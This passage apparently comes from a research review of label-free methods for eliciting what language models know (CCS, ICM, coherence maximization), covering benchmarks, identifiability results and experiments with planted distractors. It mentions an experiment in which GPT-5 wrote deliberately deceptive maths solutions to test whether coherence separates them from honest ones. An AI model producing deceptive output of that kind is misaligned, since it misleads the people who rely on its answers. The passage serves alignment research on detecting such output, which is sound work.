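Farquhar, Varma and colleagues looked for a case in which CCS recovered the mistaken beliefs of a political group, but got mostly inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They still thought there was a more than 95% chance that CCS won't directly help with alignment, and about a 70% chance that methods of this general kind won't.

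### The same problem in other fields

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result about images. When a few independent factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate a set of pictures, a disentangled representation has a separate coordinate for each factor. They showed that no method can guarantee finding such a representation from the pictures alone, without assumptions about the process that generated them.

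The simplest case has two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, both with a standard normal distribution. Define

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors are also independent and standard normal, and a suitable process can generate exactly the same pictures from them. But changing $z_1$ changes both $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, so a representation that separates the original factors mixes the new ones. Locatello and colleagues prove that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any two or more independent factors with a density, whether or not they are normal.

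Locatello et al. (2019) argue that learning disentangled representations without labels may still be possible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. For this to work, the method needs a bias towards certain solutions, and the data have to suit that bias. They trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

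Farquhar and colleagues call their result analogous to the image theorem, but that theorem applies to every method that uses only the pictures, while the CCS theorems concern one loss. So another objective could use information in the activations that CCS does not.

Recent work on identifiability, the study of when data determine their hidden causes, examines what would make such an objective succeed. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example of the difficulty. A feature takes the values $u$ and $v$ half the time each. One explanation is that two concepts occur equally often, and one always produces $u$ and the other $v$. Another is that concept $a$ occurs three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of those cases, while concept $b$ always produces $v$. Both explanations predict the same even split, but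 $v$ reveals which concept is present only under the first, because under the second $a$ and $b$ are equally likely given $v$.

Positive results come from restricting which accounts are allowed. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), some earlier guarantees assume linear relations between concepts, and others assume that only one concept influences each observed variable. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that they recover the true features in general only if those features are extremely sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Truth in a set of contrast pairs fits this condition poorly, since exactly half of the texts are true.

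*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) is more encouraging. If its assumptions about how text arises hold, a language model's activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts given the text, which gives a principled reason to try to unmix them. But even a perfect unmixing method would return concepts without names, so a user would still have to supply about ten bits of information to pick one out of a thousand.

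### A ranking from the model's prior

The CCS theorems don't apply to ICM, because flipping some of the labels generally changes its score. On the four questions above, a model that has learned the answers would probably predict the true labels from one another more easily than the "Is" labels, so ICM would score the true labels higher.

Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as their answer to the objection that many prominent features satisfy consistency conditions. It only partly answers the objection, because the score ranks labellings by the model's prior (its expectations about labels from pretraining and the prompt) rather than by what the user wants. For almost any labelling that breaks no consistency rule, one could imagine a model under which that labelling is the most predictable, so a guarantee that ICM finds the right labels has to include an assumption about the model.

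### Coherence as description length

Qiu and colleagues try to state that assumption precisely. Since coherence $\chi$ is a base-2 log-probability, $-\chi$ is the number of bits an ideal code based on the pretrained model would need to encode the labels. Maximizing coherence therefore means choosing the labelling with the shortest description. In their sauce example, mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits, and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51.

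This interpretation requires that the order of the examples not affect the total. That is exactly true for an ideal Bayesian learner, but only approximately true for a language model that reads the examples in a prompt or trains on them. Qiu and colleagues leave open how large the error is.

Short descriptions are useful because few labellings have them. If one of those few also fits a large number of known answers, it probably didn't do so by chance. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the following bound holds for every labelling at once:

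$$|\alpha - \alpha_{\text{train}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the labelling's accuracy on all questions, and $\alpha_{\text{train}}$ is its accuracy on $N$ randomly chosen questions with known answers. For a labelling that needs 100 bits, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 known answers, the two accuracies differ by at most about 0.10. With only 100 known answers, the bound is just over 1, which is no constraint because accuracies lie between 0 and 1.

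A second theorem shows that, among methods that combine known answers with a preference for short descriptions, the best guarantee comes from the prior closest to the distribution that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. They note that the theorem only covers maximizing a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and that they haven't compared their method with the alternatives experimentally.

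Both theorems rely on known answers, which a label-free method doesn't have. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that pretraining has already supplied these answers, so that maximizing coherence alone amounts to fitting the pretraining data and keeping the description short. The sun poems are a problem for this conjecture, because no pretraining text contains one particular reader's preference for the sun.

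Qiu and colleagues accept that the method could settle on a set of answers that is coherent but false. Their condition for avoiding this is that the true answers have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. Without labels, this condition seems too weak. Maximizing coherence selects the set with the shortest description, and a false set could have a shorter description than the true answers even when theirs is shorter than average.

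Their preliminary experiments gave mixed results. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to related maths problems, and a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters scored them. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each alone. But honest solutions gained more probability than deceptive ones from being read together, which suggests that truth makes answers easier to predict from one another. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to twelve science questions and four emotional ones, each time with its other answers in view. The answers became more alike in a way that had nothing to do with truth: the science answers drifted into the emotional style, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues say they chose a setup in which the effect was especially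 clear.

### Twenty bits and seven labels

A few labels can overcome a prior, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has to pick the better of two poems using one of two rules, "prefer the good poem" or "prefer the poem that mentions the sun". The model's prior favours the first rule by 20 bits, or odds of $2^{20}$ (about a million) to 1, but the user wants the second rule.

Suppose also that, under either rule, the model expects a label to follow the rule 90% of the time. When both rules choose the same poem, the label is equally probable under both and leaves the odds unchanged. When they disagree and the label follows the sun, it shifts the odds by

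$$\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 3.17 \text{ bits}$$

Six such labels contribute 19.0 bits, which isn't quite enough to reverse the choice, but seven contribute 22.2, which is. If the rules disagree on half of the pairs, the user will need about 14 labels in all. If the user's labels are in fact wrong 10% of the time, each informative label contributes about 2.5 bits on average, and the total rises to about 16.

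So a handful of labels can overcome prior odds of a million to one, provided the labels distinguish the two rules. Suppose the rules are "true" and "what a well-informed person would believe", and people can label only the questions on which these agree. Then each label contributes zero bits, so the odds stay the same however many labels are collected.

More unlabelled pairs can't replace these labels. If the model applies both rules with equal confidence, the description of the sun labelling stays 20 bits longer than that of its rival, however many pairs there are. If its confidence differs between the rules, the gap changes as pairs are added, but the change doesn't depend on what the user wants. Suppose the model predicts labels with probability 0.99 under the sun rule, but only 0.8 under the rule about quality, because quality is a matter of taste. Each pair then reduces the gap by $\log_2(0.99/0.8)$,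 about 0.31 bits. After 66 pairs the sun labelling has the shorter description, so a user who wanted good poems would have been better off with a smaller dataset. Any other clear-cut rule, such as "prefer the longer poem", could overtake the quality rule in the same way.

The ranking therefore depends on how confidently the model applies a concept as well as how readily it comes up with it. Mutual predictability gives even more weight to confidence, because the other labels in the prompt have usually made the rule clear before the model predicts the next one. ICM nevertheless did no better than guessing on the real sun poems. This may be because its search builds on the model's interpretation of a few random labels and so never came near the sun labelling.

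### The circularity objection

If "salient" means only "found by unsupervised methods", then the claim that these methods find salient concepts is true by definition and predicts nothing. Researchers sometimes infer salience from the outcome. When label-free probes on one model, T5-11B, performed at chance on a topic-classification task that a labelled probe could solve, Farquhar and colleagues suggested that the topic might not be salient enough. They may be right, but the only evidence of low salience was the failure it was meant to explain.

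The variance of the differences within contrast pairs can be computed without training a CCS probe, but using it to predict what the principal-component method will find is still circular by construction. It is nearly circular for CCS, whose loss also favours high variance. Variance would be a real test for ICM or bootstrapped prompting, which do not use the activations. Description length comes close to restating ICM's objective, but it would be an informative predictor for a probe.

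For the claim to have content, salience must be measured independently of the objective whose result it is supposed to predict. The measure must compare concepts on the same data and with the same prompt, because the concept the method finds can change from one dataset to another. It must also predict which concept the method will find before anyone runs it, which readability scores often can't do.

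The number of labels needed to reverse a model's choice is a promising measure of salience. A researcher could take fifty pairs of concepts that sort the same data differently, and count how many labels it takes to move the model from each concept to the other. If moving it from sentiment to topic takes twenty labels and moving it back takes two, sentiment is more salient, and a label-free method should return it. If label-free methods often returned the less salient concept, the salience account, or at least this version of it, would be wrong.

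## Benchmark tests in which label-free methods match labelled training

On several familiar benchmarks, the labels a model finds most predictable are close to the correct ones, though no theorem guarantees this. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 2,000 to 2,600 examples for each of three benchmarks. Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the benchmarks' own labels.

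### ICM's results

In GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the model judges whether a proposed solution has both the right steps and the right final answer. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether a possible answer is correct, on questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judges whether one chatbot response is more helpful and harmless than another. Another task gives the model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the model has to pick the man's. The models were pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

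The table gives accuracy in percent. The test sets contain 2,971 examples for GSM8K, 1,000 for TruthfulQA and 933 for Alpaca.

| Task | ICM's labels | Golden labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | – |

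On Alpaca, ICM beat noisy labels rather than golden ones, because each training pair has a label from only one annotator, while the test answers come from a majority vote of four. Its lead of 2.5 percentage points is also modest, given a sampling error of about 1.5 points on 933 test examples.

CCS did much worse, even though Wen and colleagues used its best layer and the better of its two directions. Some of the difference probably comes from fine-tuning the model on ICM's labels, since CCS involves no fine-tuning.

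Wen and colleagues write that their results at first seemed too good to be true. They reran ICM on a copy of the data without labels, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also considered whether Llama had seen the benchmarks in pretraining, but thought this less likely because its zero-shot accuracy was so low (about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K). This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model confused by a prompt's format can score 50% on questions whose answers it has memorized.

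Another worry was that Llama might perform well even with wrong labels in its prompt. Wen and colleagues therefore tested long prompts with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. ICM's labels always did substantially better. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task, which seems right and also explains why ICM's errors do so little harm. If the model already judges a wrong solution to be correct, labelling it "True" adds no new information. Random errors fall mostly on examples the model would have got right, so they make the task less clear.

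Even when all of ICM's initial labels were wrong, its accuracy on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter model fell only moderately. With ordinary initial labels, this model did somewhat worse with ICM than with golden labels, while the larger model came within about a point of its golden-label accuracy. This difference would be expected if the smaller model is worse at identifying which popular beliefs are false.

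### Who wrote the blog post

The gender task tests ICM on something models do much better than people. Wen and colleagues recruited five annotators, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing. They got 60% of 100 test pairs right, and only 53.8% of the 48 training pairs that they labelled for prompting. ICM's labels still came within a point of the golden labels, without anyone needing to know how to tell the posts apart.

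Simple word counts can also predict an author's gender, which makes Llama's "superhuman" ability less mysterious. The posts come from a collection that Argamon, Koppel and colleagues analysed in *Mining the Blogosphere*. Men used more articles and prepositions, and wrote more about politics, business, religion and the internet. Women used more pronouns and wrote more about conversations, home and romance. Two simple classifiers identified the author's gender with 79.3% and 80.5% accuracy, using counts of 377 function words and the 1,000 most informative words. The classifiers used whole blogs, averaging 7,300 words, while Llama had one post from each author. Still, many small cues in style and topic distinguish men's writing from women's. People are bad at combining such cues, but learning them would help a model predict text.

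### How much simpler methods achieve

Shrivastava and colleagues tested which components of ICM matter, using the same four datasets and similar settings. Prompts with two randomly labelled worked examples recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with long prompts that used golden labels.

On GSM8K, four examples with random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points, to 61%, and golden labels raised it to about 68%. The random labels therefore achieved 59% of the 17-point gain from golden labels. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of few-shot prompting with golden labels.

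*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels worked about as well as correct ones in few-shot prompts. The examples themselves still mattered. Accuracy was significantly lower when every example repeated the test question with a random label than with most other kinds of examples.

Random labels can only help by showing the model the format and the kind of question. So more than half of the gap that ICM closed had little to do with finding the right concept, and random-label prompting is a fairer baseline than zero-shot prompting. Over that baseline, a label-free method can gain about 7 points on GSM8K in few-shot prompting, and almost nothing on Alpaca.

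The gender task is an exception, since random labels lowered the model's accuracy below its zero-shot level. But Shrivastava and colleagues also found a much smaller gap between zero-shot and golden-label accuracy on this task than in the original experiment. Their zero-shot accuracy was about 75%, compared with roughly 65% in the earlier work, and golden labels reached about 78%. One round of bootstrapping closed the gap.

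Bootstrapping combined with consistency rules recovered 83–100% of the gap in prompting. In fine-tuning, it recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and a model trained on golden labels, while labels from random few-shot prompting recovered 62–96%. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected by the rules almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels.

Such simple rules help so much because they turn a judgment about each solution into a comparison between solutions, which removes the model's general lean towards one answer. Suppose a model leans towards "True" and gives a correct solution a score of 2 and an incorrect one a score of 1. Judged separately, both are labelled true, and one label is wrong. If the rule allows only one of them to be true, the solution with the higher score is labelled true, the other is labelled false, and both labels are right.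 The rule requires several candidate answers to the same question, which a user may not have.

None of these methods optimizes mutual predictability directly, though Shrivastava and colleagues point out that bootstrapping may still increase it. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' forum post, a mentor of the follow-up work said they had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing", and someone replicating ICM found consistency to be a much larger factor. I think they are right about these benchmarks, because the methods that use less compute leave so little of the performance for mutual predictability to explain.

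ICM is much slower than bootstrapping. Labelling 256 examples with ICM on the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 processors, because the model has to predict all the existing labels again at each step. Bootstrapping with prompts of up to 128 examples labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

### A leak, a stray space and failed reproductions

The re-examination also found faults in the original experiments, the most serious of which concerns TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues describe their consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule they applied used the golden labels. It required two answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label if their golden labels matched, and opposite predicted labels if they differed.

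One question is about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which all have the same golden label. If a model has learned that London is a capital, it can reject that answer, and the rule then excludes Saint Petersburg too, even if the model has learned nothing about that city. Deleting the labels from the data file would not have exposed this problem if the file kept the markers that link the answers.

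The leak probably inflated the 90.9% score without creating the whole effect, but it is hard to tell by how much. ICM's labels beat GPT-4o's by nine points on TruthfulQA but by no more than three on the other tasks, which is suspicious. In *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, mychiffonn left out the consistency step and got only 56–60% on 100 TruthfulQA examples, though with a different model. However, Wen and colleagues found that dropping the rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, and plain bootstrapping, which doesn't use the rule, also moved towards the accuracy of golden prompts.

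A smaller fault was a space at the end of the prompt. Llama's tokens usually include the space before a word, so a prompt that ends in a space looks like text in which a number comes next. With the extra space, the model continued "The capital of France is" with a distance from Spain instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random few-shot accuracy more. The original baselines were therefore somewhat too low, and since ICM used the same format, its scores may have been too low as well.

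Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code, even after its developers confirmed the settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the decline, but the peak can't be identified without correct labels.

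### Larger training sets

Whether label-free methods match golden labels also depends on the amount of data. GSM8K and Alpaca have over ten times more labelled training examples than the original experiments used. When Shrivastava and colleagues went from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly 10 percentage points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the extra data still brought no gain.

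Their explanation is that a large fine-tuning run teaches the model something new. On problems the model can't judge, golden labels add information that the model's own labels don't. If so, the labelled ceiling in the original experiments was only the limit of elicitation with a small amount of data, and labels could achieve much more. ICM might do better at this scale than the methods they tried, but they did not test it.

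### Moral judgments

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to a vaguer concept, using four pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For every model, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time on 2,024 everyday judgments from the Norm Bank collection, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. Models fine-tuned on these labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on human labels.

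The results were less even on ETHICS, a benchmark that divides moral questions by type. On commonsense morality, the smaller Llama went from 65% zero-shot to 86% with ICM, and Mistral-7B from 67% to 96%. Gains were smaller on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. The smaller Llama rose from 52% to 60%, and the larger one from 76% to 82%. The larger model's higher starting score suggests that the smaller one lacks some of the ability, which would make this partly a case of an absent concept. Alizadeh and colleagues leave open whether such limits come from ICM or from the models.

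They also tested for social bias, with 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. ICM made errors in 4.1% of cases, compared with 11.97% for the same models zero-shot and 9.85% for their chat versions. I don't think this shows much about moral knowledge. For each right, the correct label is the same for all 213 groups. Once the prompt labels several groups as having the right to own property, the same label is easy to predict for the next group, so any method that favours mutually predictable labels should reduce this kind of error. The benchmark also treats every group as having every right, so a model counts as biased if it denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country, even where the denial is factually accurate.

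### The opinions of particular groups

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested whether ICM could recover the views of a named group. One of their datasets, GlobalOpinionQA, contains survey questions with the most common answer in each of 13 countries. A pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama labelled claims that most people from a given country, such as Brazil, would answer a question in a certain way. The chat version of the model then used these labelled claims as worked examples for new questions.

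ICM's labels did as well as golden ones on GlobalOpinionQA (71.7% against 71.2%) and on a survey of American Democrats, Republicans and independents (81.9% against 81.0%). They also came close on preferences between styles of chatbot response (78.7% against 79.2%). A language model graded written answers to political questions out of 5 for how well they represented a group, and it gave 4.29 with ICM's labels and 4.44 with golden labels.

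This is a better test than the original benchmarks in one respect, because merely showing the format can't explain the gain. Random labels scored 61.4% on GlobalOpinionQA, below the chat model's 63.9% with no examples. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the comparison with equally accurate but less coherent labels, and ICM's labels did better in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. They report an advantage of roughly eight points on both surveys, although their results for the separate portions of GlobalOpinionQA average 71.7% against 67.0%, a difference of less than five. They conclude that coherence matters more than accuracy, but ICM's errors may equally do little damage because they match what the model would already predict.

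Some failures are not visible in the averages. ICM did not significantly improve results for Nigeria or Russia and made them worse for Brazil, but it improved them a lot for Turkey and Jordan. OLMo-3-7B, the smallest of the six models, did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues take this to mean that the method needs a base model that knows enough about people's values. Only the largest model fully matched golden labels on GlobalOpinionQA, and the others recovered about half to two thirds of the gain from those labels.

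A little human input helped where ICM was weakest. For Nigeria, Mahbub and colleagues supplied correct answers to the four questions on which ICM was least certain, one in each portion of the data, and reran the search. Accuracy on new questions reached 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. Each answer probably moved the search from a bad labelling to a better one that the model could already represent, since four answers are too few to teach a model much about what Nigerians think on other questions. The same procedure produced significant changes in only three of the 13 countries.

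### Data without a stronger rival

Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks make label-free methods look better than they are, partly because these datasets often contain no feature more salient to the model than truth. Shrivastava and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. On such data, a method that finds the most salient feature returns the same labels as one that finds truth, so even a perfect score can't distinguish them. The benchmarks do show that eliciting familiar concepts from a capable model takes little effort, often only a few rounds of prompting.

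Some of the datasets contain a second concept that could be confused with the intended one. Argamon and colleagues found that almost every word men use more often than women in the blog collection is also used more often by older bloggers than by younger ones. Labels that followed age could therefore resemble labels for gender. But the collection has equal numbers of men and women in each age group, so if the pairs were drawn at random, sorting by age alone would be right only about half the time. ICM's 79.7% accuracy suggests that naming the concept in the prompt was enough to separate gender from age.

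The opinion surveys could provide a similar test, since a question on which countries disagree needs different labels for different countries. The test would require scoring a labelling that ignores the country. If majorities in different countries usually agree, that labelling would do nearly as well as ICM's, and the match with golden labels would be weak evidence that the model can follow one group's views instead of another's.

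TruthfulQA comes closest to the case that matters most, because each of its questions has a popular wrong answer. Even allowing for the leak, a 70-billion-parameter model seems to sort these answers by truth more readily than by popularity. But people could write the benchmark only because they already knew these beliefs were false. The pretraining text contains many articles correcting such beliefs, but it would contain none correcting a mistake that everyone still makes.

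## Experiments with planted features and arbitrary preferences

Researchers have to change the data or the target to tell whether a method finds truth or the most salient feature. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues added random words and the opinions of a character named Alice to standard datasets. In 2025, Wen and colleagues tested ICM on an arbitrary preference about poems.

### Poems about the sun

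Wen and colleagues imagined a user who likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun", and labeled that poem as the better one. They then asked the pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama to judge which poem was better, without telling it about the user's preference. ICM did no better than guessing.

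They say they designed the task "specifically to be impossible", and it had to be, because another user could have the opposite taste and prefer the poem without the sun. This user would supply the same poems and the same instruction, so a label-free method would treat both users alike. If its labels were right 60% of the time for one user, they would be right 40% of the time for the other, and the average would always be 50%, however good the search or the model.

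The result is therefore not evidence that ICM misses things the model has learned. ICM may have done well at the task in the prompt. Labels based on rhythm and imagery would probably score about 50% on the sun rule, but random labels would also score 50%. Scoring the same labels against readers' ordinary judgments of quality would distinguish these cases. Another useful test would be to mention the sun in the prompt. ICM would very likely succeed then, and a model trained on correct labels should also learn the rule easily, since a single word decides every pair.

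### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues studied a more troubling failure, in which the prompt does name the target. They used three models: Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter pretrained model from 2022; T5-11B, an older model with 11 billion parameters; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained on instructions. They ran three methods on each model, using 50 random seeds per method: CCS, the principal-component method, and k-means, which divides the contrast-pair differences into two clusters.

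Their simplest experiment used film reviews. The usual prompt was a review followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is", with "positive" in one version of each pair and "negative" in the other. With Chinchilla, all three methods classified the reviews accurately. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest.

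Accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. The principal-component method and k-means now sorted the reviews mostly by the added word. Many of the CCS probes sorted them by that word with 100% accuracy, but others did not, even though the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

The CCS probes that followed the added word can't have been detecting "Banana" alone, which would fail the consistency loss for the same reason as detecting "Is" alone. They must have used the combination of the added word and the answer. In the simplified picture of the activations used earlier to explain CCS, $c_i$ is what the two halves share, $a$ is the effect of the answer word, and $s_i t$ is the effect of truth. Let $w_i$ be 1 for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed", and add a direction $b$ for the word and a direction $d$ for its combination with the answer:

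$$\phi(x_i^+) = c_i + a + w_i b + w_i d + s_i t, \qquad \phi(x_i^-) = c_i - a + w_i b - w_i d - s_i t$$

If each word and each sentiment makes up half of the data, subtracting the group averages leaves

$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = 2 w_i d + 2 s_i t$$

The word's own direction $b$ cancels out, but the combination $d$ remains. If $d$ and $t$ are roughly perpendicular, the principal-component method returns the words whenever $d$ is longer than $t$. The result therefore suggests that Chinchilla has a separate direction for a combination that seems quite useless for predicting text.

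The setup may exaggerate the effect because the methods read the activations at the last token, which in the modified prompts belongs to the added word instead of the answer. Adding any word there might make sentiment less prominent, much as extra phrases after the answer hurt CCS on GPT-J. A control in which every review ended in "Banana" would show how much of the drop comes from reading the activations at an added word and how much comes from varying that word.

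The methods did not always pick out the planted words. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a short text from two options, the correct choice remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations. The principal-component method and k-means still did well, although CCS sometimes picked out the planted words instead. The planted words also affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, and Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to its training on instructions.

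### Alice's opinion of a film

The next experiment used a person's opinion, which is a more natural rival than a random word. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and added, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." After the review, the prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It then continued "What do you think? I think it is", followed by one of the two answers.

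With Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. CCS was more consistent than it had been in the random-word experiment, and the same problem appeared at every layer that Farquhar and colleagues tested. Mentioning Alice's view once was enough to produce this pattern in Chinchilla and T5-11B. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a similar pattern appeared only after they repeated her view with lines such as "She says it's clearly positive".

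The wording of the prompt probably contributed to this result. If everyone copies Alice, the best guess for the word after "I think it is" is whatever Alice thinks. A model trained to predict text should therefore work out Alice's answer at that point, and the review's real sentiment would hardly matter. A prompt that described Alice as usually wrong, or left out her reputation, would be a fairer test of whether opinions are more salient than sentiment.

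Farquhar and colleagues also point out in a footnote that the probe may only be detecting whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match, rather than tracking an opinion. Their repeated versions don't rule this out, because every added sentence contains the same word as the opinion. It would help to use prompts that convey Alice's view without either word, for example by saying that she walked out after twenty minutes or recommended the film to all her friends.

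If matching words explain the result, the experiment is a subtler version of Banana and Shed. It would still show that the methods can miss a review's sentiment, but it would not be evidence for Farquhar and colleagues' larger worry, that the methods pick up a character's beliefs.

### Alice and the companies

Another experiment does not state Alice's opinion about the text being classified. It uses DBpedia, with half of the texts about companies and the rest about thirteen other topics, such as animals and albums. The prompt starts with three worked examples. In the ordinary version, Alice chooses the right topic each time. In the modified version, she classifies the album correctly but does not choose "Company" for either company, and the prompt includes an explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies. The new text and its two options follow. One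 member of the pair ends with Alice saying "Choice 1" and the other with her saying "Choice 2".

With the modified prompt, nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. They still did relatively well on the other topics, so their errors weren't simply a general loss of accuracy. Word matching doesn't explain this result, because the prompt doesn't include Alice's choice for the new text.

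The effect was clear with only one of the three methods, on one of the three models. In Chinchilla, the principal-component method and k-means still classified the companies correctly. T5-FLAN-XXL had high accuracy with both prompts, and T5-11B did poorly on the other topics even when Alice was honest.

The right answer is also ambiguous. The text to be completed is about what Alice says, and an anti-capitalist Alice would say the wrong topic. A probe that tracks her answer is therefore correct about the text, even though it misses the topic the researchers had in mind. In the terms used earlier, the topic may have been partly unspecified as well as outranked. Ending the text with "The correct choice is" instead would remove the ambiguity while keeping Alice in the examples.

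### Why the plots of the activations matter

An accuracy of 50% doesn't show whether Chinchilla represented the review's sentiment at all. The added text may have prevented it from doing so, in which case the label-free methods could not have found the sentiment.

Probes trained with labels are the usual check, and they did well throughout. But Farquhar and colleagues scored them on their training data. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit such data partly by memorizing it, so the probes' accuracy may be too high a ceiling for methods that don't use labels.

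Their plots are more convincing. They projected the activations onto the three directions with the most variation and coloured each point by the review's sentiment and by the added word or opinion. In the modified film reviews, the largest gap separated "Banana" from "Shed", or Alice's positive opinions from her negative ones. Within each group, a smaller gap separated the positive reviews from the negative ones. They found the directions without using the labels, so memorization can't explain the smaller gap. Sentiment was still present but had become less prominent, so this is a clear case of an outranked concept.

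In the plots for the company experiment, Chinchilla's activations formed four clusters, which one could divide either by the correct choice or by whether the text was about a company. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similar arrangement, with the correct choice along the largest direction and the company distinction along the next. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that this order was luck. If so, the high accuracy on that model was fragile, which the plots suggest but the score alone doesn't.

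Someone without labels would see the same clusters in a single colour. They could see a few ways to divide the data, but not which one matched sentiment. A handful of labelled reviews would probably be enough to identify it.

### The professor prompt

In an experiment on TruthfulQA with no planted feature, Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably use. In the plain one, they gave the model a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to interpret questions literally and to research each answer "without falling prey to any common myths". The "professor" prompt described a Professor Smith who was given the same instructions.

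On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave poor accuracy. Both longer prompts did better, especially with the principal-component method and k-means, so the improvement did not require mentioning the professor. The differences between prompts were less consistent on the other two models, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance with all the prompts.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to "irrelevant aspects of a prompt". That seems too strong for this example. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular myths, so an instruction to avoid myths is directly relevant. It might have made the intended concept clearer or led Chinchilla to evaluate the answers more carefully. The plots fit either explanation. True and false answers formed no visible clusters with the plain prompt and separated somewhat with the longer prompts. Unlike in the Banana experiment, there is no sign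 that truth was easy to see but less prominent than something else.

Farquhar and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could tell that the plain prompt was worse. Someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer would still have to choose a prompt without that information, and the plain one would look sensible.

### Accuracy without consistency, and consistency without accuracy

The original case for CCS was that truth has a consistency that few other features share. If this explained its success, methods that ignore consistency, such as the principal-component method, should do much worse. In Burns and colleagues' own results, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy and the principal-component method 69.2%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the contrast pairs, because taking the difference between the two halves of a pair removes much irrelevant information. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue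 method, which replaces the CCS loss, also performs about as well as CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues add that CCS and the principal-component method agree on individual questions more often than independent methods with the same accuracy would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions. This higher agreement is weaker evidence than the similar accuracies, because any two methods that use the same activations are likely to fail on the same hard questions.

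Roger found that CCS probes can be accurate without being consistent. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he measured the CCS loss on held-out questions. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of $0.4^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.2$. The trained probes sometimes had a higher loss because they confidently rated both "yes" and "no" as true, or both as false. Their answers were often right anyway, since they tended to be more confident in the correct answer.

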